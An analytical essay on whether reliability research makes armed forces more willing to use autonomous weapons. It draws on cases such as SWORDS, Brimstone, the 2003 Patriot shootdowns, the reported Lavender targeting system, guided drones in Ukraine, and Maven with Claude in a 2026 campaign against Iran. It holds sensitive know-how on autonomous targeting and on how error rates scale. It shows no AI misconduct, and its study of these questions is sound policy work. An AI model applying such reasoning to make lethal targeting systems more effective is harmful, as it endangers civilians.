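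The new missile has reached the fleet. Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* (2026) reports a launch in February 2026, during the American and Israeli operation against Iran, but the targets were air defences, not ships. Nobody has yet shown that a commander who trusts its targeting will fire at ships more often.

McGrath also objected to wasting an expensive missile on a stretch of sea that might hold no target. Scharre points out that drones remove this obstacle, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home. Better target recognition might therefore make militaries much more likely to use a reusable drone but only slightly more likely to use an expensive single-use missile, even if both run the same software.

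### The SWORDS robots

SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun mounted on it. A soldier steered and fired it by radio, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but its history bears on whether distrust keeps machines out of combat. According to the blog post *SWORDS* (Lemonodor, 2007), the Army first declared it ready in 2004, then held it back because the robots sometimes spun out of control. In early 2005, the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* described a year of tests meant to ensure that the robot would not malfunction and could withstand jamming. Three of the robots reached Iraq in the summer of 2007.

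The armed robots in Iraq never went on patrol. An executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, told Magnuson in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior Army leaders had safety concerns about combat missions, so the robots stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags. Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said that the turret had moved without a command and that, although the gun had not fired, "everybody lost confidence in it."

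The details of this case are disputed, which makes it weaker evidence that unreliability kept a weapon out of use. In Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), a Foster-Miller spokeswoman said the robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before it passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, and engineers had since doubled the wiring and the soldering. In the third, the motor overheated and shut down during a long test on a steep slope, and the robot slid backwards. Fahey himself told Danger Room that the robots were still deployed and that the Army would expand its use of armed robots. Years later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the chassis, rather than the turret, had moved, and that it happened in front of senior officers shortly before deployment.

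If the manufacturer is right, the commander in Iraq parked the robots because he distrusted them, even though engineers had already fixed their known faults. Fahey feared this on a larger scale, and warned that one bad accident could keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years. Research can fix a robot much faster than it can restore people's trust in it, so use may lag far behind reliability.

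The programme also had problems that greater reliability would not have solved. The Army had approved 80 more robots, but an Army spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) said that limited funding was holding them up. Nobody had written tactics for armed ground robots, and Foster-Miller's executive complained that soldiers could not develop any until they had more robots to train with. The robot was also easy to defeat; according to *Gun-toting robots*, a child could have done it by creeping up with a baseball bat.

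*Pandora's Box* (Shay 2010), a paper for the Naval War College, quotes an official statement that "some technical issues still remain and SWORDS is not currently funded." Shay did not know whether faults or policy had ended the trial. She opposed sending armed robots to Iraq and Afghanistan whether or not they worked, because she thought they would make violations of the laws of war more likely and harm the campaign to win over the population. She also noted that each ground robot of the time needed its own operator, who had to stay within a few dozen yards of it in a town because walls blocked the radio signal. Such a robot could therefore spare a soldier some danger, but it did not reduce the number of soldiers the army needed.

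The best evidence on what held SWORDS back comes from the next model, MAARS. Its makers presented it as safer and easier to control than SWORDS, and Magnuson reports that it worked as intended in a 2010 demonstration. Yet almost a decade after SWORDS went to Iraq, the US military still had no armed ground robots in its inventory. Distrust probably explains the sandbags, but a more dependable robot did not bring armed robots into use.

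Even the shortage of money is hard to treat as a separate obstacle. Officials may not have asked for funds because they did not trust the robot, in which case distrust held it back more than a list of obstacles suggests. A budget record shows only that the money was missing, so an investigator would need to examine the discussions before the budget request to find out why.

### Brimstone

The British missile Brimstone is the strongest evidence that a technical change can bring a weapon into use. Its designers meant it for a war against massed Soviet armour. A pilot would fire it towards a column of tanks, and the missile's radar would find a vehicle to hit without further help. After long delays, it entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in March 2005, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

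By then Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan rather than columns of tanks. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile had been a problem for planners since it entered service, because it relied on its radar once fired. In June 2008 the head of the RAF confirmed an urgent programme to change the seeker. The new version could also follow a laser spot that someone held on the target, so a person controlled which vehicle the missile hit. This reduced the risk of targeting errors and civilian deaths. FlightGlobal later wrote that the radar-only design had been incompatible with the rules of engagement for those conflicts, and that the laser gave crews the positive target identification they needed.

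Crews then began using it in combat, in 2008 according to FlightGlobal and in 2009 according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. The later date fits better with the plan to send the RAF's Tornado jets to Afghanistan in early 2009. The manufacturer, MBDA, received a contract in December 2010 to convert 150 more missiles and another in August 2011 to replace missiles used over Afghanistan and Libya. The British government ordered hundreds more in 2013, and in its announcement, *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks*, a squadron commander said his crews had "real confidence" in the weapon. A Typhoon jet flew its first operational sortie with Brimstone during the campaign against Islamic State, according to Janes (2019).

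Brimstone does well on all parts of the test. Reports of the planners' difficulty date from before the laser version went into combat, so nobody invented the reason afterwards to explain its success. The most obvious other obstacles were absent. In 2008 the missile was already in service, and a long-standing detachment of Tornados, the jets that carried it, was supporting the war in Iraq. The RAF still wanted a different seeker before relying on the missile there. Once it had the seeker, it used the missile in one campaign after another.

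This evidence still calls for caution, because the Tornados' move to Afghanistan created new opportunities to use the missile at about the same time as the laser did. Libya was a new war, with tanks and rocket launchers as targets. MBDA, the manufacturer, claimed a success rate of over 98 per cent in Afghanistan and Libya, but that figure is of little help in estimating how often pilots would have attacked without the missile. The contracts show that crews were using up stocks, but not how many attacks they made.

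Some of those attacks would have happened anyway with a different weapon. The same jets carried the Paveway IV, a 226 kg guided bomb, whereas a Brimstone weighs about 50 kg. As an invented example, suppose crews fired 100 Brimstones and would otherwise have dropped bombs on 70 of the same targets. The laser seeker would then have led to 30 additional attacks and made the other 70 less destructive. A rise in the use of one missile can therefore overstate the rise in attacks. But Britain's defence secretary said in 2011 that precision weapons such as Brimstone had allowed NATO to fight a dynamic campaign in Libya within the terms of the UN resolution. If he was right, some of the attacks would not have happened with cruder weapons.

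The change to Brimstone also gave people more control over it. The original missile may have been very good at hitting armoured vehicles, as its designers intended, but a person could not choose which vehicle it hit. The laser moved the choice of target from the missile to a human, which many people would regard as a model safety improvement, and this brought the weapon into regular use. Critics of safety research are therefore right that making a weapon more controllable can lead to more attacks with it. However, a person had picked the target in the additional attacks that the laser made possible, so they were quite different from the surge in autonomous killing that these critics fear.

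The missile kept its autonomous mode, though. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), a sales brochure, advertises human control "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" and also lists a fire-and-forget mode. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025) still lists that mode and presents the missile as suitable for Britain's Protector drone. A government that bought Brimstone for its laser guidance therefore has a weapon that can also find its own targets, and crews who already like the missile. In a war with looser rules, they could use the autonomous mode without further research.

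### What three cases can support

Only Brimstone clearly passes the test, and one missile is arguably too little evidence for a general claim about safety research. The selection is also skewed. Writers on military robots discuss SWORDS and the anti-ship Tomahawk because they illustrate distrust, and are less likely to write about a weapon that officers distrusted slightly but used anyway. None of the three weapons depended on modern machine learning, whose failures are harder to trace than a loose wire.

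Some weapons also worked well but were not adopted. The X-47B, an experimental American drone, landed itself on an aircraft carrier and refuelled in flight. Members of Congress were pressing for a combat aircraft, but the Navy chose to make its first carrier drone mainly a flying tanker. Scharre blames "intense cultural resistance" in the armed forces to giving combat jobs to machines. Making the X-47B even more reliable would not have removed that resistance.

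The historical record can also miss weapons that were held back by unreliability, because officials who reject a weapon early may not explain why in public. Scharre notes that the United States cancelled LOCAAS, a munition meant to search for tanks by itself, during development. CNAS (2021) mentions that the Army never fielded another group of munitions, which were designed to pick out armoured vehicles after a missile released them. Doubts about targeting might have contributed to either decision, or money might explain both.

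This objection seriously weakens the broad claim that safety research as a whole removes the restraint on lethal autonomy. Three cases can't show that unreliability is usually, or even often, what holds a weapon back, but they do show that it can be. The Brimstone missile was already in stock, its aircraft were already flying in a war, and strict rules excluded the mode it had. Its case suggests that a fix has the largest effect on use in those conditions. If a weapon still lacks a budget, trained crews and an enemy to use it against, the same fix may have no effect on use for years.

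### What armed forces say about themselves

Official statements give distrust a larger role than these histories do. The US National Security Commission on AI warned in its 2021 final report that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them, and Congress will not fund them. This fits one reading of SWORDS, in which the program lost its funding because people no longer trusted the system. But the Commission was making a prediction to support more investment in testing, so it had reason to stress the consequences of distrust.

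Later American accounts make the same connection. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles would force the Pentagon to decide which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argued that operators adopt AI they trust and refuse AI they don't. It added that proper funding for testing would speed adoption, because commanders field only systems that have passed tests they trust.

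The same article contains evidence against this. It reports that Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding and ranking targets, identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in 2024 tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In 2026 the military used Maven to help generate about 1,000 targets in the first day of its campaign against Iran. Maven may have improved between the tests and the campaign. But officers' statements about refusing systems they distrust are a poor guide to what they will do in a war, and should count for less than one case in which someone actually withheld a weapon.

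Chinese military writers express similar doubts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers were wary of using AI that wasn't trustworthy enough. They feared it would kill civilians, fire on their own side, or start or escalate a war, and some noted that it would also be less effective in battle.

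Bresnick acknowledges that the writers he studied may not know the current state of secret programmes, and that censorship may have removed some opinions. He does not claim that these writers influence the PLA. Because criticising the PLA can damage a career, he counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it may count some routine recommendations as admissions of weakness.

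Trust is only one of the obstacles the Chinese specialists describe. They also worry about communications in a major war, military data, advanced sensors and weak testing standards. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and centralised decision-making. As with SWORDS, any of these might keep a weapon out of use even after engineers had made it reliable. The study shows that some Chinese specialists see unreliability as a reason for restraint, but it does not identify a weapon that the PLA withheld for that reason.

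### When the research is public

If unreliability does hold back some Chinese weapons, published research on reliability could make their use more likely, whoever funded it. For example, an American laboratory might work out how a neural network can detect unfamiliar inputs, and publish the method for carmakers and hospitals to use. PLA engineers could then apply it to a drone. The laboratory might have concluded that its work would not increase anyone's attacks because it had checked only that the American armed forces already trusted their own drones.

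For this to happen, the method has to work on the rival's system, the rival must not already have something as good, and nothing else can be stopping the rival. Some research is easier for a rival to reuse. A general technique for measuring confidence, or a free set of testing tools like the ones DARPA released, can be useful to any army with competent engineers. The Chinese complaints about testing standards suggest a demand for such tools. A recogniser tuned to images from an American sensor is less useful to an army with different sensors. A seeker like Brimstone's is hardware, and a rival that read a scientific paper about it would still not have one for its own missiles.

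Bresnick's study documents perceived obstacles, so it cannot show whether foreign papers have removed any of them. Open publications could plausibly contribute to a Chinese weapon, since engineers everywhere read the literature, but there is no documented case comparable to Brimstone of this leading to more attacks.

A more reliable Chinese weapon would benefit China's rivals in some ways. Several of the dangers that worry the Chinese authors, such as an accidental attack that escalates, would also threaten the other side. An American admiral whose ships sail near Chinese drones has good reason to want those drones to recognise a warship correctly and to stop when their operators tell them to. But she would not want the same improvement to persuade Beijing to send out ten times as many. A laboratory deciding whether to publish therefore has to consider what holds back each army that could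 use the work, which may differ from one army to the next.

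## Check whether the weapon would be fielded anyway

A faulty weapon at the front does not prove that its owners would have sent it there regardless. They may not have known about the fault, or they may have waited until the fault was small enough to accept. Such cases therefore do not prove that armed forces would field unreliable weapons anyway, which is the reply to the worry that safety research makes military AI more likely to be used.

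### Why armed forces accept faults

The simplest reason to field an unreliable weapon is urgency. In 2003 the US Army sent Patriot batteries to protect the force invading Iraq from ballistic missiles, which planners feared might carry chemical warheads. According to FlightGlobal, one battery had to work alone because vital parts of its communications equipment were still in transit. Its operators were newly trained, and it shot down a British aircraft. Its commanders could not choose a fully equipped battery that day, and if the alternative was no battery at all, they could know about serious faults and still want it switched on.

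Fear of a rival can create the same pressure in peacetime. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre denies that an AI arms race exists but warns that competitors who believe in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this belief is already weakening standards, because AI companies and some AI safety organisations cite a race with China to justify more risk than safety engineers have traditionally allowed in defence systems. Both works make the reply plausible, but they don't show how often it is true, because neither counts the weapons that governments fielded early and would otherwise have held back.

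Cheap weapons can also be worth having even if they often miss. If each drone has a one in five chance of hitting a vehicle, ten drones have about an 89 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, provided that the misses are independent. If each drone costs a few hundred dollars, the army pays a few thousand for a probable kill and has little reason to wait for a better drone. This reasoning holds when the drones that miss crash in a field, but the price of the drones does not include the harm done if one in five hits the wrong lorry.

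That harm often falls on people who have no say in the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that experts can measure a risk but society must decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. People who live under a foreign army's drones, unlike citizens who live near a power station, cannot vote for a government that will enforce such a limit. The army may also tolerate errors there that it would never accept near its own troops.

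CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, considers what happens when several countries give in to these pressures. Danzig accepts that the American military has compelling reasons to seek technological superiority but argues that superiority does not guarantee security. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact in new ways. Based on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he expects accidents, unplanned effects and sabotage, and concludes that the United States will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

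Superiority does not prevent accidents, even if it may deter an enemy from attacking. Other countries also copy new technology quickly, often with less money and less concern for safety, and each new owner adds machines that can interact badly with everyone else's. Danzig doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the resulting risk or keep it from growing. He recommends that designers limit the damage a failure can do, that the military plan for accidents as well as attacks, and that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own systems. On this view, an American engineer who finds a better way to make a drone stop on command might do well to share it with China.

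Danzig assumes that the military will pursue new technology, so his argument cannot show that it would field a particular weapon despite its faults. The argument does give a reason to value safety work on any weapon a government has already decided to field, including a rival's.

### How autonomy can make accidents worse

A faulty autonomous weapon can do more damage than a faulty non-autonomous one, even if it fails no more often. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a failing system can do before somebody corrects it. This depends on warhead size, the number of munitions carried, the speed of attack, the area covered and how long people take to notice the failure and stop it.

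Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. He supposes that they share a sensor and a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so the fault matters only if a wrong object is nearby. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, so it is more likely to come across a wrong object. However, it can destroy only one, because it destroys itself in the attack.

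The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. One needs a person to approve each target, so the person can refuse further attacks after the first mistake. The other needs no approval and could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Its sensor is no worse than the HARM's, but nobody can interrupt it.

The danger grows with the number of copies, because they all run the same software. A rough formula for the wrongful attacks caused by one fault is

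copies × attacks per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone stops them,

up to the limit of the ammunition. If 50 drones each make two attacks an hour and a fault sends half of them at wrong targets, they make 50 wrongful attacks in an hour. If their operators can stop them within six minutes, they make five. A better stop signal can therefore save as many people as a much better target-recogniser.

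Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre points out that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that each of 1,000 gunners has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong target on any day. Their army will see about one error a day, and its officers will soon know the rate. Now suppose that 1,000 identical machines share a fault that some unusual condition triggers, on average, one day in 1,000. The average number of errors is the same, but the machines make none on most days and 1,000 on the day the fault is triggered. They have about a 69 per cent chance of getting through their first year without an error. After such a year, a commander could believe that the machines were safer than her gunners.

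Testing finds only some of these faults. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably do no harm. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a condition the tests had missed. Scharre uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a *normal accident* to argue that where many parts interact too fast for people to step in, some rare combination will eventually cause a disaster.

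He argues against full autonomy on the assumption that a person in the loop can limit the damage. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a computer warning of five American nuclear missiles and reported a malfunction, because he thought a real first strike would involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Danzig, by contrast, thinks keeping humans in the loop brings a small and declining benefit. The American soldiers who operated Patriot in 2003 had seconds to decide, compared with Petrov's minutes, and the Army had taught them not to doubt the system.

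### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that early studies found this logic too brittle for use against aircraft, in skies where objects are harder to tell apart. In its first instructions, in 1984, the Army therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. After the war the Army was proud of Patriot and began to rely on the mode.

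On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado flying back to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had less than ten seconds to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Caplin (2004), in a ministerial statement to the British parliament, named several contributing causes, including the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and criteria in Patriot's software that were too broad. According to Scharre, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a human approved the launch.

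After the first accident, commanders ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired, but this precaution helped cause a second accident. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

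American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so 18 per cent of the engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nonetheless judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected and none did any damage. The Board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot therefore shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, and this very low rate still produced an unacceptable share of wrong engagements because real targets were so rare. The rate would have had to fall to about one in 450,000 to bring that share down to 1 per cent with the same nine missiles.

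#### Who knew about the faults

The faults that killed the Tornado's crew were already known. The Defense Science Board said the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that a series of tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. In 1992, Hawley had warned Army developers about relying on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

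The soldiers operating the system knew much less. Their training never covered the misclassifications, and the Army's culture encouraged them to trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

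The institution therefore fielded Patriot despite documented faults, which supports the reply. But the crews fired because they did not know how often the software was wrong. With honest test results, they might have fired less, which could have saved lives without any improvement in the missile.

#### What happened afterwards

After the accidents exposed the faults, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. Missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, so Hawley says the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The batteries stayed in the field but launched nothing more during the invasion. No further ballistic missiles arrived, so we cannot tell how many launches the order prevented. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements.

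This episode fits the worry better than the reply, since distrust limited the use of a fielded weapon. It also suggests that research that restored trust in Patriot could have restored its permission to fire. That is less alarming for a missile-defence system, because it can shoot down only as many missiles as are fired at it, and most of its launches would protect people.

The repairs took longer than the restriction lasted. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. It later tried a new command post designed to give officers more information before they fired, and instructors began to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. But when the Army tested a major software update in 2006, Hawley found that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly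 when events departed from the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened training. Scharre says in a footnote that the Army has corrected the problems that led to the shootdowns. Hawley's account is less reassuring, but it deserves more weight than Scharre's because he worked on the system for decades and took part in the tests.

### Lavender

Lavender is reportedly an Israeli system that recommends people, rather than objects, as targets. It does not fire weapons, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it is evidence about whether an army will act on a machine's recommendations when it knows some are wrong. Most of what the public knows comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used surveillance data to score how likely each person in Gaza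 was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

The widely quoted error rate of 10 per cent comes from the same officers. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had picked and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

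A sample of that size gives only a rough error rate. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could be between about 7 and 13 per cent. At 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 people marked by mistake. This figure does not measure how many people were wrongly killed, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The result also applies only to the score required at the time. One officer said they accepted lower scores on days with too few targets, which would normally let in more errors. The staff checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but affiliation alone does not settle whether an attack on that person was lawful.

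The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. Neither side has published the sample, the scores or the records of individual strikes. The 10 per cent rate is therefore testimony from several people in a position to know, and the army disputes their account.

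If the officers are right, the army knew the error rate and used the lists anyway, as the reply predicts. Yet their account also supports the worry, because the general approval came after the accuracy check, which suggests that a worse result might have delayed it. Improving Lavender from 70 to 90 per cent before the war could therefore have helped it win approval. But an army that lowered the required score when it ran short of names might have approved 70 per cent too.

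Better accuracy would also not have prevented most of the reported harm. The officers said that the army often bombed low-ranking suspects in their homes and allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspect. Suppose, hypothetically, that the toll was lower and each strike killed the person targeted and five others. A hundred strikes would then kill 600 people. If ten of the targets were errors, a perfect list would prevent those ten strikes and save 60 people, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 450 bystanders. A lower limit on civilian deaths per strike would have saved far more civilians than any improvement in the software.

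### Guided drones in Ukraine and Russia

Both armies in Ukraine use small attack drones that fail more often than they hit. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, did not reach their targets, but that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Crews see the failures on their own screens every day, so these drones are fielded by people who know how often they fail.

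Many attacks fail because the drone loses its radio link, which can be jammed, or blocked by hills or buildings as the drone descends towards its target. Engineers have responded with autonomous guidance. The Bumblebee drone, for example, keeps following the vehicle its pilot has marked even if the link breaks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

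Those figures come from people involved in Ukraine's drone effort, and nobody has published a controlled trial. Units may give the better drones to their better pilots or save them for easier targets, which would inflate the apparent gain. The gain also depends heavily on whether the pilot would otherwise have a working link, because a skilled pilot with one is still more accurate than the guidance.

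A person still chooses the target for these drones, but Russia may have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial American processor. The service had examined captured drones, so it could describe their parts with some confidence, but it also had an interest in stressing the threat. It gave no hit rate, so the V2U may select targets badly.

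The drones support the reply most clearly on fielding, because both armies adopted them in huge numbers before the guidance worked. But guidance can still increase the number of successful attacks. Suppose a brigade receives 1,000 drones a month and flies them all. At a 15 per cent success rate it makes 150 successful attacks, and at 75 per cent it makes 750. The harm to its enemy rises fivefold even though the brigade fields no extra drones, flies no extra missions and does not need its commander to trust the drones more.

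Guidance could increase or reduce accidental harm. A drone that loses its link may fall on a house, and guidance would prevent some of those crashes. But guidance could also carry a drone to a vehicle the pilot had misidentified, when jamming would previously have brought it down in a field. Hit rates do not distinguish these cases, because they record only whether the drone reached the target, not whether the pilot chose the right one.

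### The 2026 campaign against Iran

According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic's Claude, used through Maven, helped the US military generate and rank the roughly 1,000 targets for the first day of its campaign against Iran. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Maven's managers claim that Maven has since produced 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

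These figures measure volume. The latest public figure for accuracy is still Maven's 60 per cent in the 2024 tests. Those tests measured how well it recognised objects. Planners can also combine images with other intelligence, drop doubtful targets or choose fixed sites they have known about for years, so the result doesn't imply that 400 of the first 1,000 targets were wrong. War on the Rocks says that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

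Claude could also add errors by inventing facts. The article cites a benchmark on which leading language models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those questions were not about targets, and the benchmark did not measure how Claude performed inside Maven with access to military data. The result is still a reason to check whether an articulate summary with precise coordinates rests on a real source.

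War on the Rocks does not identify any strike that went wrong because of Maven or Claude, nor does it claim that every strike was right. The volume of strikes is well reported, but the error rate is unknown. A bombed school or clinic is evidence of a terrible error, but it doesn't show that software was responsible, because people using old maps can make the same error. To attribute a wrongful strike to the software, an investigator would need to know which system first proposed the target, what it showed the analysts, and how they checked it.

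The campaign supports the reply less strongly than its scale suggests. The military kept using Maven despite knowing that it had performed poorly in 2024, but it may also have had later, better results that it kept secret. In that case, it used Maven because the software had become good enough, which is what the worry predicts. Faster or more accurate software would let planners strike more if they were waiting for targets, but if they already had more approved targets than their aircraft and bombs could hit, it would mostly change which places they hit.

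### What the four cases have in common

The drones fit the reply best, since both armies could see the failures and fielded the weapon anyway. Lavender also fits if the anonymous officers are right, although they say it was approved after a test. The Army knew about Patriot's faults but did not tell the people who fired it. In Iran, outsiders do not know what the military knew about Maven's current performance. So only the drones and Lavender suggest that an army will use a system when fully aware of its errors, and most of the drones' known errors are misses.

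The cases also suggest that an armed force reacts more strongly to errors that kill its own side. Patriot killed three allied airmen, and the Air Force restricted it within weeks. Lavender's reported errors killed Palestinians. Abraham's sources said the army later stopped generating large numbers of low-ranking targets for attacks on homes, but they attributed this partly to American pressure and did not say the error rate had prompted it. Two cases from different armies and wars cannot establish a rule, but if the pattern is general, unreliability limits the use of weapons that endanger friendly troops and does much less to protect foreign civilians.

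The choice of research project can affect both whether a commander uses a weapon and whom it endangers. Suppose a weapon's recogniser often mistakes friendly trucks and civilian cars for enemy vehicles. If a project fixes only the errors with friendly trucks, it removes the commander's main reason for holding the weapon back and leaves civilians exposed to every extra attack. Fixing only the errors with civilian cars protects civilians and is less likely to change her decision, because the weapon still threatens her own soldiers. A report would show either improvement as a lower false-alarm rate.

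Someone who claims that a weapon would be fielded anyway should be able to point to a decision that did not depend on its performance. A delivery date fixed before the tests is good evidence, as is continued use after an obvious failure. For language models, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is similar evidence, because it requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. This makes early fielding likely whether or not researchers have found a model's faults by then. But the strategy does not determine how heavily officers will use the model, and better reliability could still lead them to let it propose more targets and to attack more of those targets without checking.

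## Read the rules that make reliability a condition of use

A commander may trust a weapon completely and still not be allowed to use it. Armed forces usually want evidence that a weapon works before they issue it, and many governments want a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. If a rule allows only reliable weapons, research that makes a weapon reliable also makes it permissible under that rule.

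Under such a rule, years of research may have no effect on a weapon's use until one small improvement brings it within the limit. Suppose an army forbids any munition if more than 10 per cent of the vehicles it flags are not lawful targets. The loitering munition described earlier, with its false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, is far over this limit. Engineers then cut the rate to 0.11 per cent. This removes most of the false alarms, but 10.3 per cent of the flags are still wrong, so the munition remains forbidden. A further cut to 0.10 per cent prevents only about one more false alarm per 10,000 vehicles, but it lowers the wrong share to 9.4 per cent, and the army may then use the munition everywhere.

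This happens only if the army would have kept to its rule. If it would have waived the limit in the first serious war, it would have used the munition with the old error rate, and the research prevents wrongful attacks without adding many new ones. Most real rules fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose an improvement permits 1,000 attacks that the rule would otherwise have blocked. If there was an 80 per cent chance that the government would have obeyed the rule, the improvement adds 800 attacks on average. If the chance was 10 per cent, it adds 100. Anyone judging a project therefore needs to know what the rule says, who can set it aside, and what the government did the last time a similar rule restricted it.

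### Directive 3000.09

The best-known rule of this kind is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, many people believed the 2012 version required a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy.

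An autonomous weapon needs approval twice unless an exemption covers it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, so approval for use in open desert should not cover use in a city. If the makers retrain the software every few weeks, somebody has to decide when the accumulated changes are substantial enough to require a new review.

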